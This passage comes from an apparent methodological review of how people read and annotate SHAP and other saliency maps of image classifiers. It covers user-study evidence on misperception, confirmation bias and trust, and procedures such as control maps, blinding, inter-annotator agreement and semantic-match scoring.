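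Depth of colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the maps. But longer words received higher ratings than shorter ones of the same shade, up to a length of about eight letters. Schuff and colleagues suggest that this is because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences received lower ratings. Ratings for the same shade also rose over the course of the experiment. Word length also affected the ratings of 25 German speakers in a fact-checking task, and those of readers who saw real Integrated Gradients attributions instead of random ones.

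All of these effects are misperceptions, but another result from the first study is closer to confirmation bias. Participants gave strongly positive or negative words higher ratings than more neutral words of the same shade. They seem to have based their ratings partly on which words they would have used themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would matter. However, Schuff and colleagues inferred these expectations from the words instead of asking each participant beforehand.

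Nobody has shown that the effect of area carries over to SHAP maps of images, but it easily could. Some users color every pixel in a Kernel SHAP segment with the segment's whole value. A large piece of background and a small ear with equal values then have the same shade, and the background may look more important because it is larger. On a Partition map, as noted earlier, the large region is paler and may look less important than it is. A reader who switches between the two maps would have to correct for size in opposite directions.

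SHAP maps also require readers to weigh red against blue, which people seem to do badly. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in passing in *HIVE*, using BagNet, a network that scores each class by adding up the values in that class's heatmap. Fifty people saw four heatmaps of the same bird photograph, one for each of four classes, and had to say which class the network had chosen. They only needed to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They chose correctly 50.4% of the time when the network's prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the leading classes look alike to people.

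This result matters for SHAP because the SHAP values for a class also add up to a meaningful total, the score minus the baseline score. Someone comparing the maps for "American egret" and "flamingo" may be unable to see which total is larger.

A little evidence on the effect of colour comes from a study of radiologists looking for bone fractures, reported in Müller (2024), *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies of saliency maps. Less experienced radiologists were more accurate with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red and blue to distinguish the presence and absence of a fracture. More experienced radiologists benefited from finer detail instead. SHAP similarly uses red for evidence for a class and blue for evidence against it, so its colours may be harder for beginners to interpret than they look.

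Numbers avoid some of these problems. Schuff and colleagues found that replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length. A SHAP user can do something similar by listing the values of the strongest regions beside the map.

### Naming what lies under them

After seeing a red patch, readers have to decide what feature it shows. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* measured how much maps influence this decision. Its 64 participants, all with a technical background, had to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, they saw 12 similar examples. The network had recognised the animal in six, missed it in three and reported an animal that was not there in the other three. Half the participants also saw maps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces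 a network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Before each prediction, participants listed two or three features they thought the network responded to.

The researchers sorted the answers into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, contrast or blur. The first kind made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who did not. People who saw maps mentioned a horse's legs, tail, belly and outline more often, while those who did not mentioned its colour and the background more often.

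The maps clearly changed which features people named, but may not have made their answers more accurate. Nobody knew which features this network used, so the study could only check how well people predicted its output. They were right 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without, a difference of less than one picture in 14, and both groups were about equally confident. If the network depended on legs and tails, people learned something true from the maps, but if it depended on contrast, the maps drew their attention away from it. The study shows that maps influence which features people name, which is neither misperception nor confirmation bias.

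People found it harder to say which features the network ignored. The study also asked about this, but so many participants misunderstood the question that the researchers left the answers out of their analysis.

A 2018 experiment that Müller cites tested claims about which features a network uses against something closer to a known answer. Researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written on it. The word always matched the picture for one network and was random for another. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without words to find out what it relied on. For cabs, both networks relied much more on the picture than on the word.

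Fifty people then looked at Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad maps for one of the networks, four pictures at a time. They rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. Using the maps, they identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants said they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so an annotator's confidence is a poor basis for deciding which notes to keep.

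This experiment does not show confirmation bias, because it did not measure what people expected. It also cannot fully separate the readers' mistakes from faults in the maps. If a map coloured the caption strongly but the network hardly used it, even a careful reader would have given the wrong answer. With SHAP, a user could at least add up the values inside and outside the caption instead of comparing the two areas by eye.

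Practitioners also tend to accept the names too readily. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 people with machine-learning experience an hour to look for faults that the researchers had planted in a network that classified ten species of bird. For example, a cactus appeared in every training picture of a gila woodpecker and in no other training picture. Participants could look at SmoothGrad maps and statistics compiled from crowd workers' labels on such maps, such as how often the network "used" a cactus.

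Only four of the 18 questioned these statistics, pointing out that a label on highlighted pixels does not necessarily identify what the network responds to, which could be a colour, a texture or a shape. Two asked how the maps were computed, and nobody considered that some of the highlighted pixels might be noise. These participants trusted the maps, which is different from trusting the network, since someone can be suspicious of a network and still believe everything its map seems to show.

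Müller reports that readers do better when they get help working out what the network detected in the highlighted area. Several studies added this information to ordinary maps, for example by showing similar pictures from the dataset. In all of them, the combination was more useful than the map alone.

### Judging whether the map makes sense

In *HIVE*'s agreement task, Kim and colleagues measured how readily people believe a network's predictions when they see explanations for them. For each explanation method and set of pictures, 50 crowdworkers saw one picture at a time with the network's explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table gives the results for the two methods that produce heatmaps. The likelihood ratio in the last column measures how strongly a participant's approval indicates that the prediction was correct.

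| Method and pictures | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

With ratios this close to 1, people's approval was weak evidence that a prediction was correct. BagNet's heatmaps contain exactly the numbers the network adds up to reach its decision, so unfaithful maps cannot explain why people accepted so many of its wrong predictions. Readers might also accept many wrong predictions when shown exact SHAP maps.

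Trust in the model describes this result better than confirmation bias, the term Kim and colleagues use. They did not measure what participants believed beforehand, and they tried to keep prior knowledge out of the task by hiding the class names and using bird species that most people cannot tell apart. A participant who accepted two thirds of the wrong predictions therefore had no particular belief about the bird to confirm.

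The study also had no group that judged the predictions without explanations, so it does not show that the explanations caused the trust. Some people may say yes by default. Several other studies in Müller's review did find that maps made people agree with a network more often, without making their own answers more accurate. In one, people who saw maps agreed with the network's low-confidence predictions more often, and with its high-confidence predictions less often, than people who saw no maps.

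Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well a Grad-CAM map covered the object. A simple preference for maps whose colours fall on the bird therefore doesn't explain that confidence.

In a different task, the main one in their study, Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Participants saw four classes, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. They could often identify the class the network had chosen, whether it was right (69.2%) or wrong (53.6%). Comparing maps helped people see which class the network preferred, but not whether the network was right.

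Participants did slightly worse when they also knew the true class of an ImageNet picture. With Grad-CAM, on pictures the network had classified correctly, they scored 49.2% instead of 51.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that knowing the class name led people to favour maps that closely matched the object. Expectations could affect judgements in this way, but with 50 people per group and such varied results, a two-point difference could easily be chance.

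Experts can misread maps too. In a medical study that Müller reviews, maps improved physicians' diagnoses only when the disease was present. On healthy images, the maps led physicians to diagnose diseases that were not there. SHAP maps with a separate colour scale for each image could cause the same problem, because a physician looking for disease may mistake red patches on a healthy scan for signs of it.

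A correct prediction can also make a bad reason look acceptable. Balayn and colleagues trained their network to recognise hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, partly by the water around them. The test pictures also showed water, so the network usually gave the right answer. Participants did not think to look for such faults until the researchers prompted them. Some assumed that the map highlighted relevant features when a picture was classified correctly and irrelevant ones when it was misclassified. They reconsidered after the researchers warned them about this assumption.

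Confirmation bias can enter if readers check surprising maps more strictly than expected ones. Garbin suspected the explainer's approximations only when an attribution looked odd. A reader who reruns the explainer whenever the ear is blank, but never when it is red, will collect too many maps with red ears, even if each run gives an unbiased estimate. Neither *HIVE* nor the bird study measured how often people do this.

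### Deciding when to stop looking

The bird study contains one clear case of confirmation bias. After looking at a few pictures, one participant decided that the network relied too much on colour for most species. The participant then looked at pictures of other species to confirm this, but did not work out which colours and species were affected or look for other faults.

This evidence comes from only one person, however. Müller's review generalizes the case to "AI experts", but Balayn and colleagues do not give this participant's level of experience. The participant was also partly right, since the planted faults included a reliance on green for monk parakeets and on red for pine grosbeaks. The mistake was to turn some true claims about features into one vague general claim and stop there.

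Some other participants formed a wrong idea about a feature from very few pictures, did not check it further, and then proposed the wrong repair. Some glanced at a map and misread it because it seemed to support what they already thought. Balayn and colleagues describe what they saw in interviews but do not say how many people made each mistake. They did not set out to measure how common confirmation bias is.

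Stopping at the first map that fits a hypothesis can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose the ear is red on 60% of the maps of a network that uses ears and on 20% of the maps of a network that does not. A red ear on one map, chosen in advance, then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a reader instead looks through up to ten maps, stops at the first red ear and reports only that they found one, the ratio falls to about 1.1, because they would find a red ear for almost every network that uses ears and for 89% of those that do not.

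If the reader had looked at all ten maps and reported six with red ears and four without, the ratio would have been about 46, provided the maps were independent. The maps are the same in both cases, but the first reader leaves out the failures, and a reader who expects red ears has more reason to keep looking until one turns up.

A reader who stops after finding one fault may also write a report that implies there are no others. Two of Balayn and colleagues' participants correctly worked out that the network was not picking up the difference in body colour between two kinds of woodpecker. They did not look up the other species, so they missed that female pine grosbeaks are yellow and males are red, which explained another of the network's errors. Nothing suggests that these two were defending a belief. They may just have run out of time or ideas, but an outside observer would find it hard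 to distinguish that from confirmation bias.

### Tasks in which maps help

Maps can also help people find faults. In the bird study, two thirds of the participants identified faults successfully, and participants found an average of 3.5 faults with suitable repairs. It isn't clear how much the maps contributed, because participants also had statistics and tables of the network's errors, and no group worked without the maps. Balayn and colleagues observed that people checked their ideas more thoroughly when they had several kinds of explanation. In earlier interviews, where few explanations were available, most practitioners had skipped this step.

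The wider evidence is mixed. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared showing maps with showing no explanation. Of these 47, 55.3% found some benefit, 70.2% found no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition, and 29.8% found some harm. The percentages total more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes, and they do not show how large the effects were.

The benefits of maps depend mainly on the task. Maps rarely helped people classify pictures themselves. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and deliberately distorted maps, which suggests that they made little use of either. Maps helped more when people had to work out what a network was doing, especially when its predictions were wrong. Müller finds the most consistent benefits when people look for biases and other faults, based partly on the blinded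 study of dog-breed classifiers.

In a well-known early example, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people trusted it less after seeing which parts of the pictures it had used. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* objects that this was a very simple case with an obvious bias. That limits how far the result applies, but it may also explain why the maps worked. Snow covers a definite area, and few people expect a dog classifier to need it, so readers are unlikely to think a map highlights snow when it doesn't.

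The same maps do not help with every question about a network. According to Müller, they consistently failed to help people understand why a network confused two similar classes, such as two species of fox. The maps for the right and wrong answers looked almost the same. The choice of method can also matter. In one study of a planted artefact, people detected the network's reliance on it with Grad-CAM but did no better than chance with Integrated Gradients. They were also better at recognising when a network used the artefact than when it did not, which is another reason to be careful about claiming that a network does not use a feature.

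Interactive tools might help readers test their ideas instead of only looking for support. In the bird study, some participants ran two searches that differed by a single feature and compared the results to see how much that feature mattered. But only half the participants used the search function, while all of them browsed the maps. More recently, *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) examined how interactivity can improve explanations of image models.

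### The missing experiments on SHAP maps

None of the experiments on seeing, naming, judging and stopping used SHAP maps of images. SHAP was also rare or absent in the 68 studies from Müller's February 2024 literature search. Grad-CAM appeared in 57.4% of them, SmoothGrad in 20.6%, Integrated Gradients in 14.7% and LIME in 10.3%. Every other method appeared in fewer than seven studies, so SHAP appeared in six at most. About 62% of the studies definitely used laypeople, and only about 6% used AI experts, the people most likely to annotate SHAP maps at work.

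The user studies of ShapBPT and MorphoSHAP included maps based on Shapley values, but neither study had participants say what a network whose behaviour was already known had used to make its predictions.

Some findings should apply to SHAP better than others. Readers will probably make the same naming mistakes with SHAP, because its maps also leave them to name what is in a region. Stopping early does not depend on the method. Misperception is harder to predict because SHAP maps have two colours and regions of varying size. The maps could lower or raise trust in the model. Blue patches might remind readers that some evidence counts against a prediction, or the exact numbers behind the colours might make the maps seem more authoritative than they are.

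An experiment could separate confirmation bias from these other effects by changing only what readers expect. Researchers would take SHAP maps from 100 networks known to use dogs' ears and 100 known not to, and show the same maps to two groups, telling only the second group that dog classifiers often rely on ears. If the first group wrote "uses the ear" for 70 of the networks that do and 35 of those that do not, its likelihood ratio would be 2. If the second group wrote it for 90 and 75, its ratio would be only 1.2. Because both groups saw the same maps, the lower ratio would come from the expectation. The blinded study similarly varied what participants were told, but it recorded their ratings of a whole network, not their notes on its maps.

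## Annotating maps so that the annotations can be checked

Most people who annotate SHAP maps have a single network and don't know which features it uses, so they can't directly count their wrong annotations. They can still treat annotation as a measurement if they choose the images at random, decide which labels to use before looking at the maps, and record every result. Someone else can then repeat the work and find out whether the labels depend on the network, the photographs or the annotator.

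### Choosing the images

In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) observe that many papers argue for one kind of heatmap over another from "a few representative images". Readers can't check whether the images are representative unless they know how many the researchers looked at and how they chose which to show.

Ehrich, May and Eder (2025), in *Machine-learning—enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data*, are unusually frank about SHAP maps that were hard to read. Their network uses a cross-section of the simulated metal, along with values such as pressure and nickel content, to classify how a copper-nickel alloy deforms under friction. They coloured the cross-sections with partition-based SHAP and found that most maps highlighted sensible features of the metal, but in many cases the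 influential regions did not fit the predicted class. They show two examples and give no counts, so the mismatch could affect a tenth of the maps or nearly half.

A map that fits poorly may still be correct. Ehrich and colleagues held the pressure and the other numerical inputs constant while computing the maps, so the maps show only what the image contributed. In one example, the cross-section suggests one type of deformation, but the numerical inputs shift the prediction towards another. For predictions of the metal's final state, removing the images hardly changed the accuracy, so even an exact map of the image would explain little. Someone who kept only the maps that made sense would have missed the influence of the other inputs.

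To avoid such selection, the annotator defines the set of images the claim is about and samples from it at random. If the claim is that a network relies on ears to classify dogs, the set is all the dog photographs in the test data, including those the network got wrong. If 40 of 100 random maps have red on the ear, the share in the whole set is probably between 30% and 50%. If none of the 100 has red on a hospital tag, up to about 3% of the set could still have it. An accurate network makes few mistakes, so an annotator who wants to study them should sample and report them separately.

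### Fixing the labels

A label should describe only the map. "Red on the ear" is a good label because a second person can check it against the picture. "Uses the ear" is a claim about which features the network uses, and it needs more evidence than a single map can provide.

*Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024) steers a network's attention using people's answers to narrow questions of this kind about Grad-CAM maps. For a set of bird photographs, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk say whether the red highlight is on the bird's body. Each worker sees the original photograph, a version in which only the highlighted parts are clearly visible, and a version with the highlight in red. In a pilot study that showed only the red version, the highlight hid parts of the image and made the question hard to answer.

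SHAP maps need a few more rules, because they have two colours and often several coloured regions. For example, annotators might write "ear" if more than half of an ear is red, whatever else is red. The scheme should allow several labels per map, so that annotators can record a red collar even when the ear is red too. It also needs labels for "no clear colour" and "cannot tell", so that they don't have to guess. The best way to find such problems is to try the scheme on some pilot maps, which are then excluded from the sample.

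Fixing the list of labels in advance also limits the number of chances to find something by accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for their number. An annotator with 20 labels has a similar problem. Even if no label is really more common on one network's maps than on another's, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent difference.

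Psychologists responded to false findings of this kind with pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. For SHAP maps, a dated file listing the sample, the labels and the planned comparisons would be enough.

### Hiding the prediction and the model

Annotators should not know which class the network predicted, whether that prediction was right, which network the map came from or what the researchers hope to find. Some participants in the bird study by Balayn and colleagues assumed that maps of correct predictions showed relevant features, and annotators who can see the prediction may do the same.

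Some questions, such as whether the red regions fit the predicted class, can only be answered by someone who knows the prediction. For these, it is safer to have one person record where the colours are without knowing the prediction, and another then compare the records with the predictions, using rules written in advance.

Blinding annotators removes only some of their expectations. They can still see that a photograph shows a dog, and those who think that networks recognise dogs by their ears will still look at the ears first. Control maps can show how much this affects the annotations.

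### Mixing in control maps

A control map is made with the same photograph, explainer, baseline and drawing code as the real map, but with a different network. The annotators don't know which maps are controls. If they write "red on the ear" as often on maps from a randomized network as on the real ones, the label is not evidence of what the real network has learned.

Suppose annotators label maps of 100 dog photographs from the trained network and 100 from a randomized copy. They find red on the ear in 70 of the real maps and 65 of the controls. The label is only 1.08 times as common on the real maps, although 70 out of 100 seems impressive for such a small part of the picture. The difference of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13. If the annotators had found red on the ear in only 14 of the controls, the label would be 5 times as common on the real maps, and they could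 rule out the photographs and their own habits as the main cause.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of comparison for interpretability methods in general, and warns that an effect can be large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network. It also lists milder controls, such as networks with only some layers randomized and copies saved partway through training, which test other explanations for a label.

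| Source of the control maps | Conclusion if "red on the ear" is equally common on the controls |
|---|---|
| Same design, random weights | The label does not depend on anything the network learned |
| Same design, trained on shuffled labels | The label does not depend on learning to recognise dogs |
| Same training, different initial weights | The label is not specific to this network, but both networks may use ears |
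| Trained on dogs with their ears covered | The label is poor evidence that the network uses ears |

Some of these controls can look genuine by eye. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate explanations even when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

The third kind of control is useful because networks trained on the same data can learn different solutions. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same bird photographs with different initial weights. Birdwatchers use two markings to tell the species in one photograph from similar birds, and each network's Grad-CAM map highlighted a different one. Somebody annotating only one network could easily have made a general claim about "the model" that was wrong for the other. The fourth kind comes closest to measuring the likelihood ratio of a feature claim, but it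 requires training another network.

### Keeping the controls unmarked

*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026), a paper on statistical graphics, points out that drawing the real data in a different colour from the controls defeats the comparison, because viewers can then tell them apart by colour alone. SHAP maps can have the same problem. As noted earlier, a randomized network's map may look almost blank on the trained network's colour scale, and annotators would soon learn to recognise the pale maps.

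One solution is to give each map its own colour scale during annotation and report the size of the SHAP values separately. The earlier advice to use a common scale still applies, except when annotators are judging where the colour lies.

Annotators should also see each photograph only once, or they will remember what they wrote the first time. With 100 photographs and four annotators, the first pair could label the real maps of photographs 1 to 50 and the controls of 51 to 100, and the second pair could label the other 100 maps. Every map then has two independent labels, and each pair sees as many controls as real maps.

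Statisticians have a stricter version of this test, called the lineup protocol. As *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describes it, the researcher places the real plot at random among m − 1 null plots, which are generated under the assumption that there is nothing to find. An observer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If there is nothing to find, the observer picks the real plot with probability 1/m. According to *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), researchers usually use 19 null plots, which makes this probability 5%.

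In an example from that paper, 11 of 73 observers picked the real plot, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0171, the probability of at least 11 observers choosing the real plot if it was no different from the others. The p-value would be only about 0.001 if the 73 choices were independent, but the observers all saw the same null plots, and an odd-looking one could have drawn votes from many of them. Annotators who share a set of control maps are not fully independent either, so it is better to make those maps from several randomized networks than from one.

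A lineup for SHAP would hide the trained network's map of a photograph among maps from 19 randomized networks. If observers cannot find it, a label that describes its appearance is weak evidence about the trained network. If they can, the map differs visibly from the controls, but the difference may have nothing to do with the feature the label names, such as an ear. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) notes that a lineup is not simply an unbiased statistical test, partly because it is hard to make null plots that match the real one in everything except the signal. The trained network's SHAP map might stand out only because its colours are less speckled.

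### Measuring agreement

If one person labels every map, nobody can tell how much the labels depend on that person. At least two people should therefore label each map without consulting each other. For example, two annotators could each decide whether the strongest colour in each of the same 100 maps lies on the object or the background.

| | B: object | B: background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
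| A: object | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A: background | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 maps, but much of this agreement could be luck, because both write "object" most of the time. If each assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would agree on "object" for 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of maps and on "background" for 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, or 60% in total. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement pₒ with this expected agreement pₑ:

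κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. These annotators' kappa is a little more than a third. With only 100 maps, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction.

Kappa depends strongly on how common each label is. If A and B each wrote "object" for 95 of 100 maps and agreed on 90, their kappa would be slightly below zero, because chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5. The annotators may be competent, but the sample contains too few background maps to show whether they can recognise one. A report should therefore give the whole table along with kappa.

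The disagreements are also worth keeping because dropping them would distort the result of a study of what maps show. In the example, dropping the 25 disputed maps would leave 75 maps with perfect agreement, of which 80% have the label "object", although A used that label for only 75% of all the maps and B for 70%. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* counts a map as relevant only if both workers answer yes, and does not use maps with mixed answers to guide the network. This is sensible when the aim is to give a network clean instructions.

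If agreement is low, the annotators can discuss the disputed maps, improve the rules and label a new sample. They may settle disputed labels together for the final analysis, but the published kappa should come from the labels they gave before any discussion. The published file should contain every map, including the blank ones and those nobody could interpret.

### Agreement in two studies from 2026

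In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists assigned tissue or cancer types to real microscope images and to synthetic images that show what a network responds to. They did not judge attribution maps. The paper used three measures of agreement between their labels. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators at a time, Fleiss' kappa covers the whole group, and Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing labels.

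When pathologists labelled nine types of tissue, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.75 on real images and 0.31 on class visualizations, which are synthetic images adjusted until the network gives one class a high score. The pathologists also labelled activation atlases, which are grids of synthetic images that reproduce typical patterns of activity inside the network. Their agreement on these was 0.58 for tissue types, 0.82 for broad cancer groups and 0.11 for finer subclasses.

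The 0.82 comes from the atlas with the fewest cancer types. On two atlases with more types, agreement on the broad groups was only 0.30 and 0.37. Krippendorff's alpha for the finer subclasses was 0.24, more than twice the Fleiss value for the same atlas. A single agreement figure can therefore mislead unless it comes with the labels, images and measure used. Gustav and colleagues treat agreement as consistency of interpretation, "not model validation".

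In a study by Schneider (2026), *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, 33 participants judged attribution maps for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Seven methods, none of them SHAP, produced the maps. For each painting and search term, participants first marked the areas they considered relevant, then ranked the seven maps, shown in random order, by how well each fitted those marks.

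Schneider measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet, 0.71 for a snake and 0.62 for a left foot, but low for "lustful" and for the Sphinx in a painting by Ingres. People agreed more about maps of things with a clear outline than about maps of vaguer ideas. These values measure agreement on how plausible the maps looked, because participants compared the maps with their own marks and not with anything known about CLIP.

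### When annotators share a mistake

Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the labels are valid, because two annotators who both expect ears can overlook the collar on every map and still agree perfectly. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from a shared expectation.

The Ingres painting in Schneider's study has three left feet: one belonging to Oedipus, one to the Sphinx in shadow, and a severed one at the bottom edge. Schneider thinks the participants probably noticed only the most prominent. They still agreed fairly well when ranking the maps for "left foot". In a Botticelli, participants often marked two other women as the Virgin Mary. Adding participants with the same gaps in their knowledge could have made the agreement figures more precise without correcting either mistake.

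Readers of attribution maps can also share a wrong idea about a network. In the earlier experiment with captioned pictures of cabs, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), people who looked at maps of the network trained with matching captions wrongly thought the caption mattered more than the picture. If two of them had labelled the maps, they might well have agreed with each other and still been wrong about the network.

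Clear labels can make such a mistake more persuasive. Pazzani and colleagues asked 21 expert birdwatchers to rate, from 1 to 7, how well an explanation emphasised the parts of a bird that they considered important. Labelled arrows like those in a field guide had a median rating of 7, and Grad-CAM heatmaps had a median of 3. The arrows marked the right features of the birds but contained no information about a network. A SHAP map with an arrow to the "ear" looks much like a page from a field guide, and a reader may believe the arrow because dogs do have distinctive ears.

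Annotators can measure a shared expectation by asking a separate group to predict, from the photographs alone, which parts will be red. If the predictions match the labels on the real maps no better than they match the labels on the control maps, expectation may explain much of what the annotators wrote. The group needs to be separate because people who have just predicted "ear" may look for it on the map.

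*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 studies of AI for tissue images. Its recommended practices for validating SHAP still include inspecting the maps for "spatial and biological plausibility", along with comparing SHAP's rankings of features with known disease markers and with the results of hiding regions. Inspection can reveal a misaligned map or colour on an empty part of the slide. But a reviewer who rejects every implausible map would also discard findings like the metal tag on the X-rays.

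Innani and colleagues recognise the problem and ask researchers to move from judging whether a heatmap looks reasonable to quantitative tests. They also call for shared datasets labelled by several pathologists, with measures of how far the pathologists agree. For TCAV, they recommend negative-control concepts, which serve much the same purpose as control maps. They do not ask for such controls when people inspect SHAP maps, although expectations can influence the result just as easily there.

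## Scoring a reading across many images

Annotators can label a few hundred maps by hand, but a general claim may cover thousands of images. If somebody has outlined the relevant object in each image, a program can measure how much of each SHAP map's colour lies inside the outline. The reader then has to decide how much would support the claim. For example, "the network looks at the ear" might become "if a photograph shows a dog with a visible ear, at least 10% of the map's total absolute SHAP value lies on the ear".

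In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) propose this kind of scoring to guard against confirmation bias. They use "semantic match" to mean agreement between what the maps show and the concept a person has in mind. They tested the procedure with SHAP on tables, images and text.

### From a sentence to a hypothesis

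Each hypothesis has the form "if A, then B", where A selects the images the hypothesis is about and B is what their maps should look like. In one example, a network sorts pictures of roads into safe and dangerous. The hypothesis is that if a picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, then the box around the crossing contains at least 80% of the map's contribution.

In the image experiments, B depends on the share of the absolute SHAP value that lies inside the object's mask, which is the set of pixels in its box:

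share = Σ |φₚ| over pixels p in the mask / Σ |φₚ| over all pixels p

The validity of the hypothesis is the probability that B holds when A does. If 400 photographs show a dog's ear and 300 of their maps have at least 10% of the contribution on the ear, the validity is 75%.

Validity depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose the ear's share in ten maps is 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 34%. Validity is 80% with a cut-off of 5%, 30% with a cut-off of 10%, and 10% with a cut-off of 30%. Someone who wants to show that the network uses ears can try cut-offs until one gives high validity, and can adjust A too, for example by leaving out dogs in profile. It is safer to choose the cut-off and A on half of the images and report validity on the other half, or to report validity for every cut-off.

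### Median distance and AUC

Cinà and colleagues add two measures because a cut-off doesn't measure how far the maps are from it. Both use a distance between maps. For images, this distance is the difference in the share of each map's contribution that falls on the object. If one map has 40% of its contribution on the object and another has 10%, the distance is 0.3.

The median distance is the median of the other maps' distances from a reference map that satisfies the hypothesis. It is calculated once with each satisfying map as the reference. A small median distance means that most maps resemble the reference.

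The second measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen map that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference than a randomly chosen map that doesn't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A high AUC is weak evidence in the image experiments, because the hypothesis and the distance both depend on the same share. If the hypothesis is that the share is at least 10%, and the reference is the map with the largest share, then every map that meets the 10% threshold is closer to the reference than every map that doesn't, so the AUC is exactly 1. This would be true of any network, including one with random weights.

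The choice of distance also matters. In an experiment on a table with three features, the same model and hypothesis gave a median distance of 0.20 when the calculation included a feature that the hypothesis did not mention, and 0.09 when it left that feature out.

### Big and small shapes

The first image experiment used MALeViC, a set of artificial pictures of coloured shapes on a black background. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019) introduced the dataset. A shape counts as big or small relative to the others in its picture, so the same area can be big in one picture and small in another. Cinà and colleagues chose pictures containing only squares and rectangles, one of them red, and trained a small network to classify the red one as big or small. Its accuracy was 91.5%.

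Cinà and colleagues tested whether the red shape received at least 10% or less than 5% of the contribution, and combined these conditions with whether the prediction was correct. All the hypotheses had high AUCs, and the median distances were typically about 0.06. They conclude that every hypothesis has a good semantic match and that the red shape's contribution is limited in all the maps.

Two of these hypotheses contradict each other, because the red shape's share in a correctly classified picture can't be both at least 10% and less than 5%. Both can still match well by these measures if most shares lie between, say, 2% and 12%, because a map at 3% and a map at 11% are each close to most of the others. A good match therefore doesn't confirm a hypothesis. Validity would directly measure how many maps satisfy each hypothesis, but the paper reports only AUCs and median distances for them.

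The median distance supports part of the conclusion. If the reference map has a share below 5% and half the maps lie within 6 percentage points of it, at least half the maps have a share below about 11%. The median distance does not show that the share is small in all of them.

After seeing these results, Cinà and colleagues tested the combined share of the red shape, the biggest shape and the smallest shape, and found that it tended to be less than half. They argue that because only these three shapes should affect the answer, the network does not behave as desired and relies on spurious correlations.

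This does not follow, because a network that applied the rule perfectly would also give credit to other shapes. In MALeViC, a shape is big if its area exceeds

Max − k(Max − Min)

where Max and Min are the largest and smallest areas in the picture and k varies around 0.29. Suppose the red shape has an area of 60, the others have areas of 30, 90 and 100, and k is 0.29. The baseline is black, so hiding a shape removes it from the picture.

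| Large shapes visible | Threshold | Red shape (area 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Both 90 and 100 | 79.7 | Small |
| Only 100 | 79.7 | Small |
| Only 90 | 72.6 | Small |
| Neither | 51.3 | Big |

Either large shape is enough to make the red one count as small. If the red shape and the smallest one stay visible throughout, each large shape has a SHAP value of 0.5 for the answer "small", as in the earlier "either" model. The shape with an area of 90 gets as much credit as the biggest, although removing it from the full image would not change the answer. Credit given to the empty background would be better evidence of a fault, but the three masks do not separate the background from the remaining shapes.

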